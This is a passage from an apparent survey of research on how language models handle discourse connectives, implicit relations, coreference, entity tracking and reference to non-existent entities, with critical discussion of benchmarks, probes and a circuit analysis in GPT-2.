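A cleaner design tests the same relations twice, with and without the connective. In *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?*, Liu, Wan and Strube (2024) examined how removing the connective affects the relation itself. They deleted the connectives from 100 explicit relations in the Penn Discourse Treebank and had two trained students relabel them. For 37 of the 100, the new label differed from the original.

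Removing the connective changed the relation in some passages. In one, a bank's stock plummeted and *then* its management recommended suspending dividends. Without "then", the suspension reads like the reason for the fall instead of a later event. Other passages became ambiguous. When officers sell a business *after* competitors take over the market, the relation is temporal, but without "after" it could equally be causal. In a third group of passages, the students could see no relation.

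Some of the 37 changes probably reflect ordinary disagreement with the original annotators. The students' agreement with each other had a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.73. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If chance agreement were 30 per cent, a kappa of 0.73 would mean that the students agreed on about 81 per cent of the relations. That is good agreement, but two trained readers of the same text would still disagree on roughly one relation in five.

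If a test deletes connectives but keeps the old labels, a model that labelled the shortened texts exactly as the students did would score only 63 per cent. A large drop in accuracy after deletion is therefore not by itself evidence of poor understanding.

Liu, Wan and Strube then looked for the same effect across the whole corpus. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on relations without their connectives and compared its predictions for each relation with and without the connective. Adding the connective changed the prediction for about 30 per cent of explicit relations, but only about 5 per cent of implicit relations, for which they used the connectives suggested by annotators. When writers left out the connective, the relation was usually clear enough from the text.

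The grammatical role of the connective had the largest effect on whether a relation survived the connective's deletion. Deleting a conjunction such as "because" breaks up the sentence, while deleting an adverb such as "however" leaves two complete sentences. Length, ambiguity and whether both arguments were in the same sentence had weaker effects. A researcher could restrict a test to relations that survive deletion, but the connective contributed least to those relations.

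### What models lose without it

Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues (2026), in *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs*, deleted markers from dialogues. They used GPT-5.1 to translate two English collections of game chat into Japanese. In the main collection, one player tells another what to build in *Minecraft*. They then fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 to link each message or building action to earlier ones and label the relation. The models did equally well in the two languages, with an F1 score of 0.79 on the *Minecraft* dialogues.

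Deleting most Japanese connectives and sentence-final particles (short words that express a speaker's attitude) made little difference, but removing *demo* ("but") had a substantial effect on how the models identified contrasts. Further tests showed that the models relied mainly on the labels already given to earlier messages, and much less on what those messages said. These dialogues are very regular, since one player gives instructions and the other carries them out. Almost a third of the relations in the test set are result relations, which a model can often guess from this pattern alone. The finding that most markers hardly matter may not carry over to news or fiction.

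Older studies also suggest that connectives help. *DiscoSense* (2022) tested whether models could choose the right ending for a passage. Deleting the connective before the ending lowered accuracy for every model except BERT-base and Longformer. When both the passage and the connective were removed, all the models still scored above 30 per cent, so the endings themselves contained clues.

In *Annotation-Inspired Implicit Discourse Relation Classification with Auxiliary Discourse Connective Generation*, Liu and Strube (2023) did the opposite and added connectives to implicit relations. Their model first generates a plausible connective, then labels the relation with that connective in its input. When the generated connective was correct, accuracy was more than 10 per cent higher than with a plain RoBERTa classifier. Performance fell when they removed the generated connectives. Connectives therefore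 help even when the model has to generate them, though it can only generate the right one if it can already identify much of the relation.

Together these studies show that connectives help, but by an amount that varies greatly from one connective to another.

### Current scores on implicit relations

The standard test of implicit relations uses 1,046 examples from the Penn Discourse Treebank, and systems only have to choose one of the four top-level classes for each. Wang and Wu (2026) compare a range of systems on this test in *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs*.

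| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted (2024 result) | 50.2% | 44.1% |
| LLaMA, 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 65.1% | 57.1% |
| LLaMA, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 70.4% | 61.0% |
| Wang and Wu's system without explanations | 71.8% | 66.9% |
| Wang and Wu's system | 73.1% | 68.0% |

Their system is a small RoBERTa model trained to predict the label for each example and explain it. A larger model, Qwen-long, wrote the explanations of the correct labels used in training. The explanations added 1.3 points, or about 14 of the 1,046 relations. The best system still mislabels more than a quarter of the relations, even with only four classes. ChatGPT's score is too old to indicate what current models can do.

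*BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) tested newer models on the 17 labels of DISRPT 2025. On corpora annotated in the style of the Penn Discourse Treebank, GPT-5-mini scored 47.4 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. The fine-tuned system of Ju and colleagues, with fewer than 4 billion parameters, scored 79.0 per cent. These figures combine explicit and implicit relations, so they can't show how much a missing connective lowers performance.

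A gap of more than 30 points could mean that prompted models understand relations poorly, or that they don't know the annotators' conventions. There is good evidence that unfamiliarity with the conventions accounts for much of the gap. Tomisaki and colleagues also prompted GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, to label the translated *Minecraft* dialogues. Its F1 score was 0.41 with instructions alone, 0.60 with one labelled dialogue in the prompt and 0.72 with four. Its F1 score on the relation *narration* rose from 0.00 to 0.68. The four dialogues probably showed the model when the annotators used that label, since so few examples are unlikely to have taught it to recognize that one event follows another.

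*BeDiscovER* reports a similar result for the word "otherwise", which can serve several functions in a text. GPT-5-mini chose the right function 35.5 per cent of the time when the prompt only listed the labels, and 71.8 per cent when it defined each one and gave an example.

Asking a model to put shuffled sentences back in order tests it without labels. GPT-5-mini restored the exact order of 75.7 per cent of very short stories, and DeepSeek-R1 restored 77.1 per cent. Both could use pronouns and other clues as well as relations, but the task is hard without some sense of which event leads to which. On film plots, the longest texts in the test, both got about 23 per cent exactly right. Long texts are harder to get exactly right, even for a model that understands them equally well, because one misplaced sentence makes an answer wrong.

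### DiscoTrack

*DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) is a benchmark that covers relations alongside other aspects of discourse. It has 11 tasks in four modules and spans 12 languages, but only relation classification is available in all 12. The salience and bridging tasks exist only in English.

The relations module has three tasks:

- **Classification.** The model receives two pieces of text and picks one of the 17 labels. In one example, new artificial twines end the sisal boom, "and Mérida slowed to a more sleepy provincial capital". The answer is *causal*. The connective "and" is present but doesn't name the relation.
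- **Explicit connectives.** The model must copy a sentence and put curly brackets around each connective. In "If you prefer larger cupcakes, then add a half a cup", both "If" and "then" need brackets. For a sentence with no connective, it must answer with a fixed phrase.
- **Implicit connectives.** The model must supply the missing connective. Between "The French then moved" and "to capture Mexico City", the answer is "in order". Some pairs have no suitable connective, and the model must recognize that too.

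The entities module tests whether a model can identify the entity a text mentions most often, count the mentions of a given entity, and decide whether two marked expressions refer to the same thing. For the last task, Bu and colleagues made the wrong pairs difficult by using the incorrect antecedent that an automatic coreference system rated most likely.

*Salience* is how important an entity is to a text. Bu and colleagues measured it by counting how many of five summaries of a text mention the entity. If all five summaries of the story about Ida Brandt mentioned her and two mentioned Niels, she would score 5 and he would score 2. In one task, the model has to name the three most salient entities, and in the other it has to choose the more salient of two.

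*Bridging* is a link between two different things, where the reader needs one to identify the other. In the story, the reader must infer that "The oven" is the bakery's oven. In the tasks, the model must detect such links, classify them into 11 types and find the earlier expression.

GPT-5, a model from 2025, got these scores across all available languages. *Zero-shot* prompts contained only instructions, while *few-shot* prompts also included some worked examples.

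| Module | Task | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | Choose among 17 labels | 48.0 | 38.4 |
| Relations | Mark explicit connectives | 39.6 | 42.9 |
| Relations | Supply an implicit connective | 11.7 | 23.3 |
| Entities | Name the most mentioned entity | 34.5 | 36.0 |
| Entities | Count an entity's mentions | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Entities | Same entity or not | 60.7 | 73.2 |
| Salience | Name the three most salient entities | 56.2 | 59.3 |
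| Salience | Pick the more salient of two | 54.2 | 67.8 |
| Bridging | Detect a link | 53.7 | 54.3 |
| Bridging | Classify the link | 21.9 | 31.5 |
| Bridging | Find the earlier expression | 38.5 | 39.0 |

For comparison, two people solved 30 randomly chosen English items from each task. They beat every model on every task but did not get a perfect score on any. They did worst on supplying implicit connectives, a task Bu and colleagues describe as partly subjective. GPT-5 reached little more than half the human score on detecting bridging links and finding the earlier expression. With 30 items per task, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 points, so only large gaps between people and models are informative.

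Several of the low scores are hard to interpret. People also disagree when they count mentions, because the answer depends on what counts as a mention. But GPT-5's root mean square error on English texts was about 8 mentions, which is worse than always answering 10. Bu and colleagues balanced the true counts evenly between 1 and 20, so that constant answer would have had an error of about 6.

GPT-5's most common mistake in choosing relation labels was to call a *causal* relation an *explanation*, which it did 222 times. In the benchmark, a causal relation links an event to its cause, as when Kim falls because Mary pushed her. An explanation gives the grounds for a claim, such as that a hat will fit because the speaker has had the same one before. Both go with "because", so the model found the right kind of link but missed a finer distinction. Worked examples lowered its score on this benchmark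 by almost 10 points, whereas GPT-5.5 improved greatly when Tomisaki and colleagues gave it whole labelled dialogues. Short examples may not be enough to convey how annotators use 17 labels.

### Why DiscoTrack doesn't isolate the effect of markers

GPT-5's scores in the table, 40 per cent for explicit relations and 12 per cent for implicit ones, come from tasks that test different skills, so they don't show how much better it handles explicit relations. In the explicit task, the model must find connectives and bracket them in a strict format, but it never has to name the relation. A model could understand every relation in a text and still fail because it bracketed a word that the annotators didn't count.

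GPT-5's uneven scores across languages show how far it is from understanding discourse relations. It scored 60.7 on the explicit task in German but only 7.6 in Thai. Yet the fine-tuned system of Ju and colleagues labelled almost 97 per cent of Thai relations correctly, helped by the language's many connectives.

In the implicit task, a model must predict the connective an annotator chose, and several often fit. Between "The oven failed in the first winter" and "She borrowed money from him", a writer could put "so", "therefore", "as a result" or "consequently". A model that picks a different one from the annotator has understood the relation but gets no credit. GPT-5's score doubled with worked examples, and in Chinese it rose from 12.6 to 39.8, which suggests that part of the difficulty is guessing which connectives annotators prefer.

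The classification task could provide a fair comparison, but it combines explicit and implicit relations in one score. A clean version would show the model each explicit relation twice, once with its connective and once without, and ask the same 17-way question both times. People would have to relabel the texts without connectives, because more than a third of the labels might change.

### Inferring facts from a connective

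Deleting connectives shows how much of a relation a model can recover from content. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) does the reverse, removing the useful content so that a model has to rely on the connective. Its sentences are about invented things:

> Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes.

> Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes.

The model must say whether wugs are leafy vegetables. Wugs are made up, so it can't rely on general knowledge. The answer is yes for both sentences. The speaker prefers wugs because they are leafy in the first sentence, and even though they are leafy in the second. Swapping "love" and "hate" changes both answers to no.

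Other items test whether a model can infer from "I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice" that daxes are a kind of wug, or can tell from words such as "before" and "once" which of two festivals started first. The full set has 740 sentences with 41 connectives. Each sentence appears in 12 differently worded prompts, which makes 8,880 questions. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The 17 models had at most 14 billion parameters each.

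On causal connectives, 13 of the 17 models were at least 5 points above chance. Only a version of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on the reasoning of the larger model DeepSeek-R1 scored above 75 per cent for both reasons and results. It also scored highest on examples of a category, at 82 per cent. On concessions, all 17 models were at chance.

A good score on "because" is by itself weak evidence that a model uses the connective, so the results for causes and concessions need to be read together. A model could ignore the connective and get every causal item right by assuming that people prefer things with properties they love and without properties they hate. With the same assumption, it would get every concession wrong. Some models did score below chance on sentences that open with "although" or "even though", as they would if they relied on this assumption.

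The items about time allow another shortcut. A program that always named the festival mentioned first would be right on 92.5 per cent of items with connectives such as "before" and "then", but on only 56.4 per cent of those with connectives such as "after" and "once". Studies of the models' internals could test whether they do this. One type of time item is also doubtful, because the benchmark treats "Wugfest happened even though Daxday took place" as meaning that Daxday started first, when the sentence barely indicates the order.

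Neither model size nor the frequency of the connective explained the failures on concession. The researchers note that recordings of brain activity show people also find concessions harder to process than causes. They acknowledge that some contexts would cancel the inference they expect. Even so, the chance-level scores for every model are striking, because the sentences are short and plainly worded.

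The researchers then replaced the invented things with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale". Accuracy rose for every type of connective, though least for concessions, and, unlike before, it increased with model size. A model can answer this example from the learned fact that mangos are fruit while ignoring "because", so tests built on familiar facts are likely to overstate how well models interpret connectives. Such facts probably also help models label relations when the connective is missing.

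## Tests of coreference and entity tracking

Connectives link the events in a text, and so do the people and things it mentions. Researchers test three abilities in this area, and a model can have one but lack another.

*Coreference resolution* means linking mentions of the same entity. In the story of Ida Brandt, that means building one chain for Ida and another for her brother Niels. *Entity tracking* means keeping a correct record of where things are and what state they are in. If Niels puts the account book in a drawer and Ida later moves it to the safe, the model must record that the book is in the safe. When a model writes, it must also introduce an entity before referring back to it. For example, it should not follow "Ida never owned a car" with a sentence that begins "The car", because there is no car to refer to.

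### Linking mentions in 19 languages

A yearly competition tests coreference resolution in many languages. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which eight teams entered ten systems. The texts came from 27 collections in 19 languages and included news, novels, Wikipedia articles, transcribed conversations and parts of the Bible. Human annotators had marked which expressions refer to the same entity. Speakers of some languages, such as Czech and Spanish, often leave out pronouns, so systems also had to work out where a pronoun was missing and which entity it referred to.

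The 2026 round concentrated on *long-range entities*. Novák and colleagues define an entity's range as the number of words between its first mention and its last. For each collection, they give the range that 95 per cent of entities stay within, and they call the collection long-range if it exceeds 1,500 words. The figure is 11,583 words for a collection of French novels, 430 for one of the Czech collections and 82 for the Latin one. Even long documents may have no long-range entities marked, because annotating them is so laborious that some projects avoid it. The transcripts of spoken Czech, for example, come in pieces of 50 sentences, and annotators linked mentions only within each piece.

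The main score, *CoNLL F1*, averages three F1 scores that measure how well a system's answer matches the annotators' on links between mentions, individual mentions and whole entities. A mention counts as found if the system identified its main word, such as "brother" in "Her brother Niels". Entities with only one mention are not scored.

If a system handles the six-sentence story perfectly except that it treats Ida as two women, one in the first two sentences and one in the rest, the three scores are 91, 88 and 76. The CoNLL F1 is 85, which is 15 points below a perfect score, although the error would ruin the story for a reader.

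These are the averages over all 27 collections for some of the systems:

| System | Type | CoNLL F1 | CoNLL F1 if the whole phrase must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorPipe, seven models combined | specialised | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| CorPipe, one model | specialised | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| LatticeNLP | Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | 74.3 | 41.8 |
| UWB | mainly Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | 73.8 | 40.8 |
| PortNLP | Qwen3 14B, fine-tuned | 68.7 | 65.3 |
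| Stanza | specialised | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| Organizers' baseline | specialised | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Landcore | Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 46.2 | 40.5 |

CorPipe marks the mentions in a text and then estimates which earlier mention each one refers back to. It is built on umT5, a pretrained model with 6 billion parameters, so even the specialised systems rely on language models. The systems in the separate language-model track instead generate a copy of the passage with a label at each mention. The best of them scored within three points of the best specialised system, down from a gap of 13 points the year before.

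The prompted model, Haiku, did worse than the baseline, although its prompt contained detailed instructions and usually three labelled examples from the same collection. This is weak evidence against prompting in general, because Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models and only one team tried the approach. Much of the deficit may come from unfamiliar labelling conventions, as it did when models had to label discourse relations. For example, Haiku supplied almost none of the missing pronouns in Catalan, Spanish and Polish. Haiku did better than the baseline on Ancient Hebrew, where the baseline had little training text, scoring 61.4 against 31.7.

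### Characters who last a whole novel

Novák and colleagues also scored each document separately and ordered the documents by the range of their entities. CorPipe and LatticeNLP scored about as well as the range grew, while the other systems got noticeably worse. UWB used much the same model as LatticeNLP and did about as well overall, but its score dropped by roughly 15 points on the documents with the longest ranges. To save money, UWB had processed four collections through a sliding window. One of these was the French novels, on which UWB scored 60.5 and LatticeNLP scored 80.2. The difference therefore probably comes from how the two teams fed text to the model rather than from a limit of the model.

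This analysis is approximate because a document with long-range entities also contains many short-range ones, which affect its score. Novák and colleagues tried to design a score for long-range entities alone but gave up, since an entity slightly below the cut-off would have counted as completely missing.

A high CoNLL F1 alone doesn't show that a system has tracked a character as one person throughout a book. In the French test novels, 95 per cent of the annotators' entities stayed within 4,435 words. CorPipe and LatticeNLP scored above 80 on these novels, but the entities they found had much shorter ranges. The prompted Haiku came closest to the annotators' range, at 3,575 words, but scored only 46.7. Results on the Dutch novels were similar. The highest-scoring systems may be splitting main characters into several people, like the two Idas, although finding many extra short-range entities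 would also lower the range figure.

A test from psychology measures the effect of distance more directly. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) uses texts in which a phrase refers back to something mentioned earlier. In one, a mechanic kicks a metal chair, and a later sentence mentions "the metal furniture" he kicked. Readers slow down at such phrases when the first mention is far back, and speed up when the text's title draws attention to what the phrase refers to.

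Zhang and colleagues measured the surprisal of the later phrase in five open models. In the first experiment, the earlier mention was about 6 or 15 sentences back, and the title either focused on it or did not. In GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-12B and Mistral-7B, surprisal was lowest when the distance was short and the title focused on the mention, and highest when the distance was long and the title did not. A title therefore seems to help models with reference as well as with section order, though it can also lower surprisal by using related words.

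Despite the higher surprisal, Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Mistral-24B almost always answered correctly when asked what the phrase referred to in this experiment. A harder set of 19 texts added a second object of the same kind, such as a wooden desk that the mechanic walks past. People find typical distractors like the desk more disruptive than unusual ones, such as a shelf. None of the models reproduced the full human pattern of difficulty. That would not be a flaw if the models were just less easily distracted than people, but Llama-3.1-8B also often answered questions about these texts incorrectly. The sets of texts are too small to say much about differences between the models.

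### What a high coreference score proves

Annotators don't agree on what counts as coreference, so the same score can mean different things in different collections. The competition's Turkish collection has 73 entities per 1,000 words and its French novels have 7, partly because annotators marked only certain categories in the novels, such as people, places and vehicles. In a collection of English fantasy stories, annotators worked from the viewpoint of an all-knowing author, so a stranger revealed as the king in the last chapter counts as the king from the first page, even though readers couldn't know this yet.

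*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, a doctoral thesis (Porada, 2025), found that results across seven datasets often depended on how each one defined coreference, and that the ranking of systems could change from one dataset to another. When Porada gave five systems the same kind of underlying language model, most of the improvement reported over five years disappeared. A newer system may therefore score higher because it uses a better general-purpose model, not because it has a better method of finding coreference.

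Mistakes in preparing the data can distort scores too. The baseline scored only 6.8 on the competition's Latin collection because the conversion software had ignored some of the annotators' groups of mentions. After Novák and colleagues corrected the conversion, the same system reached about 37 in a preliminary test.

Winograd items, which ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, seem to avoid the problem of definitions because each has one obvious answer. In an example that Porada discusses, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school". A model can answer by judging that a late riser has less time. The item supplies the pronoun and the candidates, so the model doesn't have to find them. In ordinary text, a system must find the mentions and often choose among many candidates. Grammar and distance are frequently better clues there than plausibility,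 and Hobbs showed in 1978 that simple rules based on such clues can resolve many pronouns.

A high score on such items is therefore weaker evidence of coreference ability than it seems. Porada found that language-model methods that did better on one style of test did not necessarily do better on the other. Models could also judge plausibility inconsistently, and in experiments first published in 2021 they could rate a person breathing as highly plausible but a dentist breathing as implausible. Those models are now old, but the objection to the test still applies to newer ones, since a model that judges plausibility very well could still link mentions badly across a long text.

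When language models copy a text, they sometimes leave out a bracket or change a word, which could leave a correct coreference link unscored. The competition's organizers therefore supplied a program that repairs the brackets and aligns the copy with the original.

The last column of the table shows a larger effect of this kind. LatticeNLP and UWB marked only the main word of each mention, which the main score allows. If the whole phrase must match, both lose more than 30 points and fall below the baseline, while PortNLP, which marked whole phrases, becomes the best of the language-model systems. Each system's ability to link mentions is the same in both columns. GPT-5's low scores on some of DiscoTrack's entity tasks may also partly reflect that benchmark's strict answer formats.

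### Following objects through a story

In early tests of entity tracking, a prompt listed the contents of numbered boxes, described a series of changes, such as moving a glass from Box 6 to Box 4, and asked what one of the boxes contained. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) summarises the results. Kim and Schuster found in 2023 that models trained purely on text failed even with 175 billion parameters, and that the ability first appeared in GPT-3.5, which had specialised training on code. A 2024 study by Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal found it in smaller open models, but only after training on 500 billion tokens of code for a model with 13 billion parameters, or 2 trillion for one with 7 billion.

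Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that the boxes were the problem, because following them is more like running a program than reading a story. So they wrote templates for short stories about people tidying their rooms. In one, Sophia puts a key into a basket and notices a photo there. She moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, then glances out of the window. The model has to say where the key is. The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

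Drożdż and Heilbron gave the same stories, except those at the hardest level, to 48 people. Participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, either in their own words or by choosing between two continuations. The researchers left out people who scored below 50 per cent on a task. The rest correctly answered 75.3 per cent of the open questions and 79.3 per cent of the two-choice questions. Accuracy on the open questions fell from 87.2 per cent at the simplest level to 65.0 per cent at the fourth.

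Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that people struggle with complexity rather than length, because it made no significant difference whether a question was about an object mentioned early or late in the story. This is good evidence that people weren't simply forgetting the objects mentioned longest ago. But the more complex stories were also always longer, so the experiment can't fully separate complexity from length. Padding the simple stories with irrelevant sentences would have done so.

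Language models were tested by comparing the probabilities they assigned to two continuations. Among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 53.5 per cent in the smallest to 89.6 per cent in the largest. Drożdż and Heilbron estimated that the models reached human level at 410 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of the smallest model that had succeeded on the boxes test. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (72 billion) were almost always right at every level.

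Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words such as "kel" or unlikely ones such as "volcano" and "happiness", and accuracy changed by no more than 3 points. A model therefore doesn't need to know where people usually keep things.

Other shortcuts remain possible, however. In all the published example questions, the last sentence that names an object also names the place where it ends up, so a model can answer by finding that sentence and copying the place. A question about everything in a box is harder, because the answer can depend on several moves in and out. The gap between 410 million and 13 billion parameters may therefore be due to the different questions as much as to the more natural stories.

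Another weakness of comparing continuations is that a model can sometimes choose correctly just by favoring places the story has already mentioned. In one example, Dora puts a photo into a bag. The right continuation has her take it from the bag, and the wrong one has her take it from a drawer that the story never mentioned. Some of the published examples for the harder levels have the same flaw, but in one of the others, the wrong continuation has Dora take a watch from a bag where it had been earlier in the story, so a model has to track that she moved it.

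Even so, the study is good evidence that small models can find the latest location of an object among several that move. Models that failed the older tests with boxes may therefore have been able to follow a simple story. Drożdż and Heilbron don't claim that the models understand stories as well as people do, and their longest examples are only a few sentences long. They also can't rule out that code in the models' training data helped.

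The form of the test also made a large difference. Instruction tuning raised the accuracy of OLMo 2 models on open questions by up to 52 points, but didn't improve their choices between continuations. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the choices fell from 88.5 to 78.0 per cent, and it still answered only 55.3 per cent of the open questions correctly after tuning. A model can therefore answer a question wrongly even when its probabilities favour the right location. De Langis and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked models whether stories contradicted themselves.

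### Referring to things that don't exist

A model that tracks objects correctly can still refer to something the text never introduced. Schuster and Linzen (2022) studied this error in GPT-2 and GPT-3 in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*. "Arthur owns a dog" introduces a dog that the next sentence can refer to, but "Arthur doesn't own a dog" does not. Saying that someone *fails* to write a book or *wants* a pet rat also doesn't introduce a book or a rat.

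At first the models did well, usually giving a continuation about the dog a relatively higher probability when the dog existed. But a model could do this by learning that "it" seldom refers to a thing after a negative sentence. Schuster and Linzen therefore mentioned two things in each context, as in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", and compared a continuation about the dog with one about the cat. They also swapped the animals and the order of the clauses to make four versions of each context.

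The models were usually better than chance, but often got some of the four versions wrong. The smallest GPT-2 preferred the same continuation in all four versions more than half the time, so in those cases the context did not change its choice. GPT-3 did so only 7 per cent of the time. People almost always chose correctly.

Schuster and Linzen also had GPT-3 and the largest GPT-2 continue these contexts. In about a fifth of the continuations, the model referred to the thing that didn't exist. Given that Chris knitted a hat but failed to knit a bag, for instance, GPT-3 wrote about the bag as if he had made it. The researchers forced each continuation to begin with "the", which makes such references more likely than in free writing, and only one person labelled the results. A fifth is therefore a poor estimate of how often these models made the mistake in ordinary prose, but the results show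 that they made it in text they generated themselves.

*LIEDER* (Zhu and Frank, 2024) tests Llama 2, Llama 3 and two older GPT models on short texts in which one, both or neither of two people owns a dog. Each text continues with "The dog is very cute" or "The dogs are very cute". All the models treated "the dog" as requiring that someone own a dog, and preferred "the dogs" when there were two. But after "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too", most of them treated "the dog" as being as acceptable as when only John owned one, although it is unclear which dog the phrase refers to.

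Zhu and Frank suggest that the models failed to register the second "a dog" as a new animal. Accuracy rose significantly when they changed it to "a different dog", which fits this explanation. The mistake could matter in a long story with two doctors or two letters. Each comparison had only 16 items, though. People also got this one right only 75 per cent of the time, so the sentence is less clearly wrong than one that refers to a dog that doesn't exist.

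The models also did better when the existing animal came second, closer to the continuation. Zhu and Frank found the same effect in the 2022 data, where it may explain part of the inconsistency. People also preferred nearer things, so this preference alone doesn't show that a model has misunderstood.

A newer test shows how much particular words can influence the result. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 models and the two older GPT models with 104 participants, 85 of whom passed the attention checks. In one test, "A farmer worked in the field. He dreamed of the harvest" is fine, but if "A farmer" becomes "Every farmer", "He" has no particular man to refer to. The Llama models showed the expected preference about 75 per cent of the time, and people almost always did.

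In tests of negation, all the models preferred "The farmer owned a cow" to "The farmer didn't own a cow" as the context for a sentence about the cow being away on the meadow. But when that sentence began with "In fact", they all preferred the context without a cow, while people's judgments stayed the same. This may be because "In fact" often follows a denial. The result suggests that the models' earlier success depended partly on familiar wording. They had similar trouble with double negatives, which people handled better.

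None of these tests includes a model released after 2024, partly because they need token probabilities. Other recent work suggests that models still struggle with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that when a question was negated, recent open and closed models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Few people would ask such a question, and it doesn't test whether models track which things exist. But a model that overlooks "not" in a short question may also overlook it in a story that says a character does not own a dog.

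## Evidence from inside the models

A model can answer a question about a story incorrectly for different reasons. If it names the wrong person as the one who lent Ida Brandt the money, it may never have linked "him" to Niels, or it may have made the link and then failed to use it. It can also answer correctly by a shortcut, such as repeating the name mentioned last. To tell these cases apart, researchers examine the numbers the model computes as it processes the text.

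### Reading a property and changing it

A transformer processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are its *activations*, and they include the hidden states that MAUVE and CHORD use. *Probing* means training a small classifier to read some property from the activations. For example, a researcher might collect the activations at the word "she" in thousands of short stories, label each with the woman "she" refers to, and train the classifier on most of them. If the classifier then does much better than chance on the rest, the activations contain information about who "she" is.

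A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. For example, it could learn to read how many words a story has had so far, even if that number never affects what the model writes next. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes, which is called *intervention*. In the most common version, *activation patching*, they run the model on two texts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and let the computation continue. If the answer changes in the way the copied information predicts, the model was using it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) distinguish between information that probes show is present and information that patching shows plays a causal role.

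A probe can miss information stored in a form that a simple classifier can't read, and an intervention can put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce.

### Probes for discourse relations

Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, probed 23 open models for discourse relations in 13 languages, after mapping the labels of several annotation schemes onto a common list of 17. Their probes used attention scores, which measure how much each token draws on earlier ones. For every attention head, they took the highest score within the first piece of text, within the second, and between the two. They trained a small neural network to predict the relation's label from these scores. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would give 3,072 scores per relation.

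The probe on a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters was right 49.1 per cent of the time. DisCoDisCo, a specialised system that Eichin and colleagues trained on all the languages together, scored 47.9 per cent, 10.3 points below the best probe. This comparison favours the probes, because separate versions of DisCoDisCo for each collection did 17.8 points better than the joint one. Still, attention scores alone clearly contain a lot of information about discourse relations.

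Eichin and colleagues then probed each layer of their best model, Aya-23-35B. Accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15. For Turkish and Thai, it fell by almost half in the later layers, then partly recovered in the last one. The languages therefore have most in common in the middle layers. A probe trained only on English reached 48.2 per cent accuracy on Portuguese and 49 per cent on Spanish.

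Contrasts and concessions, which share one label, were among the easiest relations for the probes to identify, while explanations and evaluations stayed hard in every layer. The probes may be partly detecting the connectives themselves. The Thai collection contains only relations marked by explicit connectives, and it was the only one where a probe trained on a single language clearly beat the probe trained on all of them. Since the study changed nothing inside the models, it can't show that they use this information when they write.

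### A circuit for "so" and "but"

In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) intervened in a model to look for a *circuit*, a small set of connections between a network's components that is enough to produce a behaviour. They designed a task in which only the connective determines the answer. The prompt offers two continuations, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed", followed by either "Bob is hungry so" or "Bob is hungry but". The model should choose the first after "so" and the second after "but".

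The search ran on GPT-2 medium:

1. The model processes both versions of the prompt, and the researchers save the activations.
2. For each connection, they estimate how far the model's preference would move towards "he goes to the canteen" if that connection carried its value from the "so" run while the rest of the network stayed in the "but" run.
3. Testing every connection separately would be slow, so they use an approximation. For a connection from component *u* to component *v*, the effect is roughly

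$$g \approx \left(z_u^{\text{so}} - z_u^{\text{but}}\right)^{\top}\nabla_v L$$

where *z* is the output of *u* in each run and the gradient measures how sensitive the preference *L* is to the input of *v*. This made the search about a thousand times faster.

4. They average the estimates over 32 examples of a relation, rank the connections, and patch only the top ones to see how much of the full model's preference returns.

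About 200 connections, or 0.2 per cent of the total, restored roughly 90 per cent of the preference. The same number of random connections restored almost none of it. A circuit from an unrelated task, completing "Mary gave a beer to" with the other name in the story, levelled off at around 50 per cent.

The circuit is strikingly small, but its origin makes the finding less general. GPT-2 medium could not do the task at first. After training on the prompt format with mismatched continuations, it scored 46 per cent on the original connectives and 58 per cent on the swapped ones, where chance is 50. Both scores reached 80 per cent only after further training on the task itself. The experiment therefore shows how a fine-tuned GPT-2 uses a connective, and some of the circuit may not have existed before the fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini wrote the alternative continuations, with instructions to make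 each relation as obvious as possible.

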